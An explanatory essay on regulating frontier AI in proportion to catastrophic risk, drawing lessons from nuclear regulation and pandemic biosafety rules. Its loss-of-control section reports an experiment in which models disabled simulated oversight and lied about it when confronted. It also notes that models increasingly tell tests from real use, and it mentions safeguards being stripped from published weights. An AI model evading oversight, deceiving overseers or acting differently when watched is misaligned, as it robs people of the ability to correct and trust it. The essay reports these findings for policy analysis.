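# Regulating AI in proportion to catastrophic risk: the role of legislators, companies and experts

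## What would it mean to treat AI like nuclear war or a pandemic?

In the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, signatories called for making the prevention of human extinction by AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

More than 500 academics and industry leaders signed the statement, according to *Dan Hendrycks*, TIME's profile of the director of the Center for AI Safety. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included professors at Chinese universities and Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Leaders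 of Meta, another large AI developer, had not signed, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

The one-sentence statement contains no policy, so its signatories did not agree to a law, an agency, a treaty or a limit on anything. Hendrycks left policy out on purpose. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, he told the New York Times that the organisers had not wanted to dilute the message by pushing a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions".

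Other open letters suggest that the breadth of support owed much to that choice. Bengio signed a 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development, but the only head of an AI company to sign was Elon Musk, according to the overview *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the newsletter *AISN 65 Measuring Automation and Superintelligence*. Hinton and Bengio were among them, but as of October 2025 no leader of an AI company was. A pause and a ban are both drastic, so this is weak evidence about how company heads would respond to milder rules. Altman had asked Congress to regulate AI shortly before the 2023 statement came out.

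Some critics distrusted the warning. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, accused the industry of shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. That suspicion is more plausible for company heads than for retired professors or a former disarmament official, and a warning can be correct even if it benefits the person giving it.

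### Frontier models and what they can do

Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass deaths or enormous economic damage, with human extinction as the extreme case. Lawmakers set their own cut-offs. California's 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the cut-off at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Human extinction would cause more than a hundred million times as many deaths as an incident that killed 50 people, so two people who both speak of catastrophic risk may have very different events in mind.

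Most of the worry is about frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. A frontier developer is a company that trains them. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) trace the term to a white paper they wrote with others in July 2023, which defined a frontier model as one that might severely threaten public safety. Under either definition the frontier moves, and a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is now far behind it.

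A moving definition is awkward for legislators, who need a line that a company can check before it starts work. The usual answer is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. California's is 10^26 operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the original run. A developer can estimate how much computation it will use before training, but it discovers a model's abilities only afterwards, sometimes long afterwards. However, as Anderljung and Korinek point out, computing power is only a proxy for a model's abilities, which are themselves only a proxy for its risk. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference by Chinese and foreign experts, uses no fixed threshold. It defines the frontier by capability, with a boundary that shifts according to the tools and permissions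 people give a model.

A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them after that. Publishing the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which removing the safety filters from one of Meta's published models cost less than $200 in technical resources.

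As of December 2026, frontier models can make discoveries that directly affect national security. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics. The companies reported them to the US government, see no immediate threat to the public, and plan to move their own systems to newer, unaffected standards by the first half of 2027. Frontier models also work as agents, which use software tools to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. Qiao and colleagues report that some systems match or exceed human baselines in tests of particular kinds of task. Agents are also improving quickly, so a rule that takes two years to write will apply to models that did not exist when drafting began.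 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose evidence stops before December 2025, found agents that could reliably finish some programming jobs of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.

### Three routes to catastrophe

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Most of these risks, such as fraud or bad advice, are nowhere near catastrophic. But the most extreme risks in each category could kill very many people.

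Deliberate misuse is the easiest risk to picture. Someone who wants to release a dangerous pathogen but lacks the training to make one could ask a model for help with the laboratory work. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. The tests did not establish that the models would give such help, and it remains unclear how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still holds novices back.

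Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or correct. For this to happen, a system must be able to undermine control and tend to use that ability, and somebody must deploy it where it has the access to do harm. Researchers have produced small versions of this behaviour in the laboratory. In one experiment, they gave models a goal to reach "at all costs"; the models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. The instruction strongly encouraged this behaviour, so the experiment is better evidence of ability than of tendency. In the catastrophic version, a system would copy itself to outside computers and keep working while its operators tried to shut it down.

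Experts disagree sharply about how likely that is. Some consider even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 were not capable enough, but AI has progressed quickly in the year since. They also reported that models had become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

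AI failures can spread through society even when nobody misuses AI and no system escapes human control. If hospitals, banks and power companies all handed routine decisions to agents that share one underlying model, a flaw in that model could hit all of them on the same day, and each breakdown would slow the repair of the others. Disruption already spreads this way through ordinary infrastructure. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights kept running late because road and rail delays stopped airline staff from getting to work. The evidence for AI agents is still thin, and researchers have raised the possibility of correlated failures more often than they have measured it. Society could also fail more slowly, if people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually stop directing events themselves. California's definition of catastrophic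 risk refers to a single incident and lists dangerous acts by a model, so it fits misuse and loss of control much better than it fits these society-wide failures.

A safeguard against one route to catastrophe may be useless against another. Vetting customers makes misuse harder, but it does nothing about a system that escapes its developer's control before it has any customers.

### Who could act

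A lever is a power to stop, delay or change the development or release of a model. Qiao and colleagues argue that responsibility should depend on such powers, so that each actor answers for what it actually controls, knows about and can respond to.

Legislators create legal duties, set penalties for breaching them and decide which agency will enforce them. Executive agencies turn those laws into detailed rules, and some test frontier models, as a centre in the US Commerce Department does. Courts interpret the laws, order compensation for harm and can overturn a rule that exceeds an agency's powers. Developers choose what to train and when to release it, and they know far more about their models than anyone outside. Chip and cloud suppliers sell the computing power needed to train frontier models, so they can stop a project before it starts by refusing to sell. Experts in companies, governments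 and universities design tests and estimate risks, but on their own they can only advise.

### Three meanings of "in proportion"

Hardly anyone argues for a disproportionate response to AI. California's legislators wrote that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Bengio and colleagues want institutions to act in proportion to how severe and how likely the risks are. Qiao and colleagues come closest to a working scheme. They put quick containment first for harms that are frequent and spread fast, and recommend steady monitoring for harms that build up slowly. Where the damage might be widespread and hard to reverse, they want tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, limits set in advance and a way to shut the system down.

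The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war adds a yardstick from outside AI, and people use that yardstick to ask for quite different things.

Treating AI like nuclear war or a pandemic could mean giving it equal political priority, with as much money, talent and attention from heads of government as the other two dangers receive. Hendrycks called for this in the 2023 press release, asking for "the same level of effort" that the world had put into nuclear risk. A government could meet this demand without regulating any company, by setting a large research budget and making AI a standing item on the cabinet's agenda.

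It could also mean governing AI through the same kinds of institutions, such as licences, inspectors and treaties. Anderljung and Korinek complained in January 2024 that putting up an apartment building involved more public oversight than building a frontier model. For the riskiest systems, they proposed requiring a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company would have to convince the regulator, as companies do in aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. Hendrycks later joined Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in a very different proposal that also has a nuclear precedent, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Lawfare described in an interview with him as a deterrence regime. Under it, great powers might sabotage one another's AI projects rather than risk domination by one of them or a catastrophic loss of control.

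The remaining demand is for the same risk tolerance, meaning the highest probability of a given harm that a regulator or a society will accept. Suppose a country accepts a yearly chance of one in a million that a reactor accident will kill a thousand people. Equal tolerance means accepting no more than that chance of an AI accident of the same size. If the real chance is one in ten thousand, the AI system is a hundred times too dangerous, however much the government spends on research. A system with a chance of one in a hundred million would meet the standard, even in a country with no AI regulator. The standard is hard to apply in practice because nobody can estimate this probability for a frontier model the way engineers try to for a reactor.

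A person can accept one of these demands and reject the others, and several people have done roughly that. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, signed the 2023 statement and explained why two days later in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He did not think AI could cause human extinction, and he supported only the demand for equal priority. He would put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket", and he thought that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He also agreed with critics who wanted more weight on the harms that AI was already causing, and he resolved to stay away from group statements in future.

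Anderljung and Korinek accept regulatory institutions but don't specify how much risk to tolerate. In their scheme, regulators examine the evidence and decide. A country could copy nuclear licensing procedures exactly and still allow a higher chance of disaster from AI than from a reactor because it expects great benefits from AI.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. It argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions, which leaves little room for nuclear-style institutions. Someone who finds this convincing may still be as strict as a nuclear inspector about how much danger is acceptable, but believe that the danger is much smaller and that ordinary rules will keep it small.

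## How is nuclear risk regulated, and what carries over to AI?

Nuclear power is the usual model for people who want AI companies to get permission before they act. In the United States, nobody may own or run a commercial reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026) describes two ways of getting one. On the older route, a company applies for a permit to build and then, once the plant is built, for a licence to run it, so it can spend billions on a plant and then be refused the licence. On the newer route, the NRC settles the safety questions before construction and issues one combined licence, but the plant may start only after the Commission finds that it meets the criteria listed in the licence. Interested parties can ask for a hearing on either route, usually before one lawyer and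 two technical experts. A first licence typically lasts 40 years.

The NRC stations at least two inspectors at every operating site. These inspectors monitor the plant's condition and respond to events, while specialists visit to check areas such as fire protection and security. The agency combines the inspectors' findings with performance data from the company and puts each reactor in one of five categories. On 1 July 2025, 92 reactors were in the best category, two were in the second, and none were in the other three. The NRC can fine a company up to $372,240 per violation per day, revoke its licence, or order a plant to shut down immediately.

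In AI, the construction permit would become permission to start training a model, and the operating licence would become permission to release it. This two-step approval would suit AI less well, because engineers can learn a lot about a reactor from its design, but a training plan reveals much less about what the finished model will be able to do. Regulators would therefore have to rely mostly on the second approval. The danger also starts earlier in AI, because someone can steal or misuse a half-trained model, while a half-built reactor contains no fuel. Resident inspectors would carry over better, because developers use new models internally before releasing them. An order to shut down would work for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but it wouldn't affect weights that other people have already downloaded.

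Until the 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Many people came to think it favoured promotion over regulation. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and gave promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. In 1979 investigators still found traces of the old attitude at the NRC. The lesson about combining these roles applies almost unchanged to AI, because the federal centre that tests frontier models belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business.

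### How safe is safe enough?

The US government licensed reactors for about two decades before it had a method for estimating how often they would fail. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, engineers instead made pessimistic assumptions about hypothetical accidents and relied on several layers of protection. The lack of a reliable estimate of the risk from AI is therefore a weak reason not to regulate it.

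The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986. It stated them first in words: people should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant, and the risk to society should be no worse than that from competing ways of making electricity. Two numbers put this into practice:

- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the chance of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the chance of dying in all other accidents. If the ordinary chance of accidental death is 1 in 2,000 a year, the reactor may add 1 in 2 million.
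- For people within ten miles, the chance of dying from a cancer that the plant causes should be at most 0.1% of the chance of dying from cancer for any other reason.

People often quote another figure alongside these, a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The Commission had left a similar limit out of its 1986 statement, but in 1990 it endorsed this one as a benchmark for judging its accident-prevention rules. Core damage means the fuel overheats badly. It doesn't necessarily kill anyone, because a strong containment building may keep the radioactive material inside. If all the roughly 95 American reactors only just met the benchmark, the country could expect a damaged core about once a century. The NRC's expert advisers also wanted containment to prevent a large release in at least nine cases out of ten, which would bring the chance of such a release to 1 in 100,000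 per reactor per year.

The NRC uses these figures to judge whether its rules are strict enough overall, not to decide whether a particular plant gets its licence. In 1990 the Commission thought risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards.

To estimate the chance of core damage, engineers start from the failure rates of parts. If a plant loses outside power once every 20 years, and its backup generators all fail in one of every thousand such outages, it will lose all power about once every 20,000 years. Engineers repeat this calculation for many sequences of failures and add up the results. They have decades of records to work from, and the NRC also counts near misses. Between 2015 and 2024 it found 74 events that carried at least a one-in-a-million chance of core damage, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the count began.

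Nobody has records like these for frontier models, which developers replace every few months. Even with such records, multiplying the failure probabilities would be unsafe, because safeguards can fail together. Two diesel generators can fail for the same reason, and engineers try to allow for that. If a developer uses one copy of a model to watch another, both may have the same blind spot, and nobody knows how often that happens.

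In 1983 the nuclear regulators left sabotage out of their safety goals because they had "no basis for measuring risk" from it. A saboteur looks for the weakest point, so a pump's past failure rate is a poor guide to what a saboteur will achieve. Past failure rates are a poor guide to deliberate misuse of AI for the same reason, and to an AI system that works around its operators. The limit of 1 in 10,000, which some may want to borrow for AI, therefore never covered the nuclear risk most like the ones they fear. Counting near misses is easier to copy because it depends more on honest reporting than on a theory of how models fail.

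### Who pays after an accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 encouraged companies to invest in nuclear power by capping what a plant's owner could owe the public after an accident. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance*, the owner must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If the damage is greater, the owners of every large reactor in the country have to contribute, whoever caused the accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) put the maximum contribution at $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, the total is:

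95 × $158 million + $500 million ≈ $15.5 billion

A 5% surcharge can bring the sum above $16 billion. The owners pay their shares only after an accident, in annual instalments. They owe nothing beyond the cap, so taxpayers or victims would bear the rest. Congress has undertaken to review any accident whose damages exceed the cap and do what is necessary for "full and prompt compensation", according to *Senate Report 109-99*.

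The cap weakens an owner's incentive to prevent the worst accidents, since a disaster that did $200 billion of damage would cost the owner no more than one that did $16 billion. The shared pool gives owners a reason to care about safety at each other's plants, because each can lose money through another's carelessness.

Frontier developers could form a similar pool. Five of them would each have to promise $3 billion to match the nuclear industry's second layer, which would give each a financial reason to ask how carefully the others were working. Setting the premiums would be guesswork at first. Deciding who should pay would also be harder than for a power station, which has one operator, because a model may pass from its developer to a company that adapts it and then to a customer who misuses it. A $15 billion pool would cover many incidents of the size that California's law addresses, but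 it would cover very little of the cost of a pandemic, and insurance could not compensate for extinction.

### Inspection by competitors' engineers

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. President Carter's commission of inquiry recommended that the industry ["set and police its own standards of excellence"], and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant has been a member since then. *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, noted that INPO had no legal authority over its members.

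INPO's main tool is the peer review. About 18 to 25 experienced people, many on loan from other companies, visit a plant. They watch the staff at work and control-room crews handling simulated emergencies, then compare what they see with INPO's own standards, which are often stricter than the law. A smaller team visits midway between full reviews. INPO scores the plant from 1 to 5, tells the utility's chief executive the result in person, and later checks that the company has dealt with the problems. If the company ignores INPO, INPO's head goes back to the chief executive, then to the board, and can finally suspend the company's membership. Jim von Suskil, an executive at the power company NRG Energy, told Claims Journal (2010) that chief executives at INPO were "really challenged by their peers". Borrowed staff also learn how another plant solves the problems they face at their own. In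 2025 INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe how bad safety practices were before the accident and how much INPO changed them. The title comes from a speech in which Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other nuclear executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) explains why this was true. Countries can make electricity in other ways, so after one bad accident the public may demand the closure of every nuclear plant, including the well-run ones.

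A regulator and insurers backed the self-regulation that Rees described, which made it much easier for INPO to get companies to comply. When INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it tells the company, and if the company does not report the breach, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out. The NRC can then close the plant. INPO's reports also go to the industry's mutual insurer, and the results affect premiums. Membership in INPO is voluntary on paper, but a company that lost it would be in serious trouble. Jack Devanney, a fierce critic of the NRC, wrote in an essay on why INPO works that a plant outside it would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

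American reactors run better than they used to. They produced under 50% of their maximum output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010, according to Taylor and Wolak, and unplanned shutdowns have become rarer. INPO probably deserves a good share of the credit, but the NRC also changed after Three Mile Island, and nobody can fully separate the two effects. The public cannot check INPO's work, because INPO keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly. The campaign group NukeWatch objects that INPO leaves no public record, whereas the NRC must.

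*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which some of the leading developers set up, could do useful safety work in AI, as similar bodies have in nuclear power and aviation. I think the nuclear precedent is less encouraging than it looks.

 

In a set of slides, James Ellis, a former head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), listed the conditions that had made INPO possible: a single accident that transformed the whole industry, regional companies that competed little, nearly identical technology, and no trade secrets to protect. Frontier AI developers have had no such accident, compete for the same customers, and guard their methods closely.

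Taylor and Wolak's comparison of nuclear power with banking is discouraging too. Regulated prices limited what a utility could gain by taking risks, whereas banks could make a great deal of money from them. Governments also thought they could manage without nuclear power but considered banks indispensable, so one bank's recklessness did not threaten the rest with permanent closure. AI companies can also make a great deal of money from risk, and if governments come to depend on AI, one company's recklessness will not threaten the others with permanent closure either.

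INPO is now trying to extend its methods to technology start-ups. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that nine companies were taking part in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, but only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one start-up, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully. INPO's Jeff Place said in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) that some newcomers wanted to protect their designs, and that INPO was drawing up confidentiality agreements with them. In July TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO itself (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News, 2026). Companies that want to protect their designs can evidently take part, but they take longer to persuade.

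### Keeping track of plutonium

The NRC and INPO mostly try to prevent accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) deals with the danger that a country will divert nuclear material from a civilian programme to make a bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA checks, called safeguards. The United States has nuclear weapons but still opens eligible civilian facilities to the IAEA.

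A country begins by declaring what nuclear material it has and where. Each facility then keeps accounts, much as a bank does, and inspectors compare the accounts with the material by counting, weighing and taking samples. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. The central calculation is simple:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The gap should be close to zero. The IAEA decides how large a gap matters using the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material with which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or an amount of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction.

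Inspectors should also notice a loss before anyone could turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA's usual target for detection is one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing. Measurement error can still hide a large loss from the accounts. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error can hide 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

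Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium. They are physical objects, few companies can make them, and an inspector can count them. About 32,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach the 10^26-operation threshold in California's law in three months. An inspectorate could therefore call 32,000 chips a significant quantity and try to find any undeclared group of chips within a few weeks. Physics largely determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the chip figure would go out of date because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation.

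Accounting cannot detect the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Stolen plutonium, by contrast, shows up in the accounts as a loss. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023, and no stocktaking at Meta could have revealed it. Copying may take only hours, so even the IAEA's one-month detection target would be far too slow. Inspectors could check how well a developer guards its weights, but after a theft they would have nothing to recover. This is a serious weakness in proposals for an AI inspectorate modelled on the IAEA, unless its inspectors concentrate on chips and unfinished training runs.

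Governments also had a head start with nuclear energy. The American government built the first reactors and bombs, and private companies could not own the fissile material until 1964. By the time utilities wanted reactors, the state already had laboratories and trained people. Jeff Place himself began his career on the Navy's nuclear submarines. With frontier AI, private companies have most of the experts and chips, so regulators have to catch up. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) warns that recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits for clear proof of danger may start too late.

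### Did the nuclear rules do more harm than good?

Winter and Bullock also present the best-known objection to copying nuclear regulation, which is that strict rules made reactors expensive, utilities burned fossil fuels instead, and the pollution has probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths. Figures from the NRC's own advisers support this reasoning. According to the NRC history, they estimated in 1980 that pollution from a coal plant generating 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little over a year's output from a large reactor, would kill between 10 and 200 people. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, they proposed a ceiling of 10 delayed deaths from cancer and a goal of fewer than two. If a safety rule delays a reactor for a year and coal replaces its output, the rule can easily cause more deaths than it prevents, and the deaths from coal pollution won't be counted as nuclear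 accident deaths.

Extra rules may not make nuclear plants safer. Wildavsky and Nichols argued in *Nuclear Power Regulation* in the 1980s that adding more and more safety measures often fails to do so.

It is harder to say how much of nuclear power's decline was the regulator's fault. The NRC has issued 14 combined licences since 2012. Companies later gave up six of them, and only two reactors with such licences are running, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The rules may still have made the other licensed plants too expensive to build, but cheap natural gas and the industry's record of construction overruns would have put off many investors anyway.

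Winter and Bullock reply with the example of nuclear weapons. However badly the rules for power stations have aged, hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear bombs. People who want no regulation of AI are therefore assuming, often without saying so, that AI will never become that dangerous. This is an argument against having no rules at all, but it does not show that every frontier model needs a licence. Winter and Bullock would avoid such licensing and other heavy rules for now, and spend almost without limit on expertise, information and legal powers that the government could use later.

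The harm from delay is also less certain for AI than for reactors. A coal or gas plant usually runs in place of a delayed reactor, and researchers can estimate the deaths that plant causes. If an AI model is delayed, people keep using the previous one, and the loss depends on what they would have discovered or prevented with the new one. That could be very little, or a treatment that saves many lives.

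The United States has recently been loosening its nuclear rules. In May 2025 President Trump issued four executive orders on nuclear power, including one directing the NRC to shorten its reviews. In June 2026 the NRC capped its licensing fees and set a reduced rate of $154 an hour for some work on advanced reactors, compared with a standard rate of $337, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*. Companies in the federal pilot programme can get authorisation from the Department of Energy, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's job of promoting nuclear power. For those reactors, the government has partly reversed the 1974 separation of promotion from regulation.

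Part of the motive is the demand for electricity to run AI. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that the government is using a supposed AI arms race to justify political interference in nuclear safety, and that the public may be exposed to more radiation as a result. The NRC also plans fewer inspections. Camacho reported that its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended the cuts by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. The established utilities built that culture over four decades as members of INPO, but most of the start-ups in the pilot programme have not yet joined.

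## How is pandemic risk regulated, and what carries over to AI?

Pandemics are harder to watch for than nuclear accidents, because regulators know where every reactor is, while a pandemic can begin on a farm, in a market or in any of thousands of laboratories. Governments have therefore built two largely separate systems. The first uses laboratory and trade rules to keep people from starting an outbreak by accident or on purpose. The second is a set of international agreements for detecting and containing outbreaks, most of which start naturally.

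Laboratory accidents have caused outbreaks. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing and infected nine people, one of whom died. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a similar accident.

### Rules for laboratories

Of the main American safeguards, only the select agent rules are law for everyone. The rest depend mostly on federal money.

| Safeguard | Status in the United States, December 2026 | Who must comply |
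|---|---|---|
| Biosafety levels | Official advice, which funding terms and the select agent rules can make binding | Mostly federally funded laboratories |
| Select agent rules | Law, with criminal penalties | Anyone holding a listed microbe or toxin |
| Limits on making pathogens more dangerous | Funding condition | Institutions that take federal life-science money |
| DNA order screening | Funding condition, in full force from October 2027; otherwise voluntary | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers that want their business |

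Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4. At level 1, people work on an open bench with microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, so air must flow into the laboratory and not out of it. At level 4, which includes work on Ebola, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle everything inside sealed cabinets. In 2023, Anthropic loosely based its AI Safety Levels on these levels. However, microbiologists choose a level largely from the record of past infections, and a new AI model has no comparable record.

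The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, also has guidelines for experiments with altered DNA, under which a committee at each institution reviews the work. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes replacing these nearly 50-year-old guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards.

The select agent rules are the closest thing in biology to a reactor licence. Congress strengthened them in 2002, after letters containing anthrax killed five people. Anyone keeping one of several dozen listed microbes and toxins must register with the government, pass a security check, accept inspections and report any theft, loss or release.

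Even these rules can fail badly. For about a decade, the US Army's Dugway site in Utah sent live anthrax to more than 80 laboratories because staff thought they had killed it with radiation. The Army found out in 2015, and only because a company in Maryland noticed that its sample was growing.

Regulators may also not know that a laboratory exists. In December 2022 a city code inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. The building held an unlicensed private laboratory with about a thousand mice and containers labelled with the names of dangerous pathogens. The laboratory had no federal research grant and had registered no select agents, so no federal biosafety inspector had reason to visit. Similarly, an AI regulator can find the few companies that train frontier models, but a small group that downloads a published model and removes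 its safeguards is as hard to find as the Reedley laboratory.

### The ferret experiments

In 2011 two teams made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered the virus, then passed it from ferret to ferret until it became airborne. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin combined a gene from H5N1 with genes from the 2009 pandemic flu. NIH had funded both projects, and nobody outside the usual grant and safety reviews had considered whether the viruses should be made.

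The argument began when the teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government asked an advisory board of scientists and security experts to review them. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could only advise, so the decision stayed with the journals. Their editors agreed to wait while officials looked for a way to give the full papers to people who needed them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments, which ended up lasting about a year.

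Officials then found no lawful and practical way to share the details with selected people only. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) gathered a group of experts, most of them flu specialists, who preferred full publication. In March the advisory board reviewed revised papers and changed its position, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government still insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending the revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one, and both papers were published in full by June.

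The funder could have refused the money at the start, but nobody weighed the danger until the viruses had been made and the only choice left was about publication. The journals had power over that choice but little expertise in security, and the advisory board that raised the danger had no power to enforce its advice. The one legally binding permission came from export law, which was not written for this purpose.

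A government that first examines an AI model just before its release is in a similar position, because the weights already exist and someone could steal them. Unlike the journals, AI developers can let selected people use a model on the company's computers without handing over the weights.

### American policy since May 2025

Over the following years the US government wrote a series of policies on such experiments, all of them conditions of funding. The latest was due to start on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a new policy within 120 days and told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily.

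The new policy arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, including making a microbe more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment and recreating an extinct one. Federal agencies may not fund research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing one of these outcomes. The ban would almost certainly cover Fouchier's experiment.

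For a borderline proposal, the researcher declares in writing whether the work might qualify, and a committee at the institution helps assess the risks and benefits. A single independent review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. If funded work unexpectedly turns dangerous, the researcher must stop and report it within 24 hours. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and up to five years of eligibility for more.

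AI regulators could copy the audits quite easily. A company that tells the government its new model has no dangerous abilities would know that inspectors might pick that declaration for a full check.

For now, the policy does not restrict privately funded work of this kind. Institutions that take federal funds must report it, but those that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Work done purely on computers is also exempt unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern, although the White House will convene a group to monitor the combination of biology and AI.

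Many microbiologists think the ban goes too far. The American Society for Microbiology objected that it would hinder the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. The 40 projects that agencies suspended in 2025 will stay suspended until the new procedures are in place. About half of them are on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

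The trouble arises partly because the government replaced a list of microbes with a description of dangerous results. Researchers can check a list quickly, but it misses dangers nobody thought to include. A description can cover those dangers, but people argue about what it means. Legislators regulating AI face the same choice between a compute threshold and a definition based on what a model can do.

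### Checking who buys DNA

In 2002, scientists built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. The sequences of the 1918 flu and smallpox are now public too, and nobody can make them secret again. But most people who want a long piece of DNA still have to buy it, and the seller can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this screening to software that private groups developed in the mid-2000s for companies to use voluntarily.

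Voluntary screening of DNA orders worked poorly in at least one realistic test. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised DNA fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

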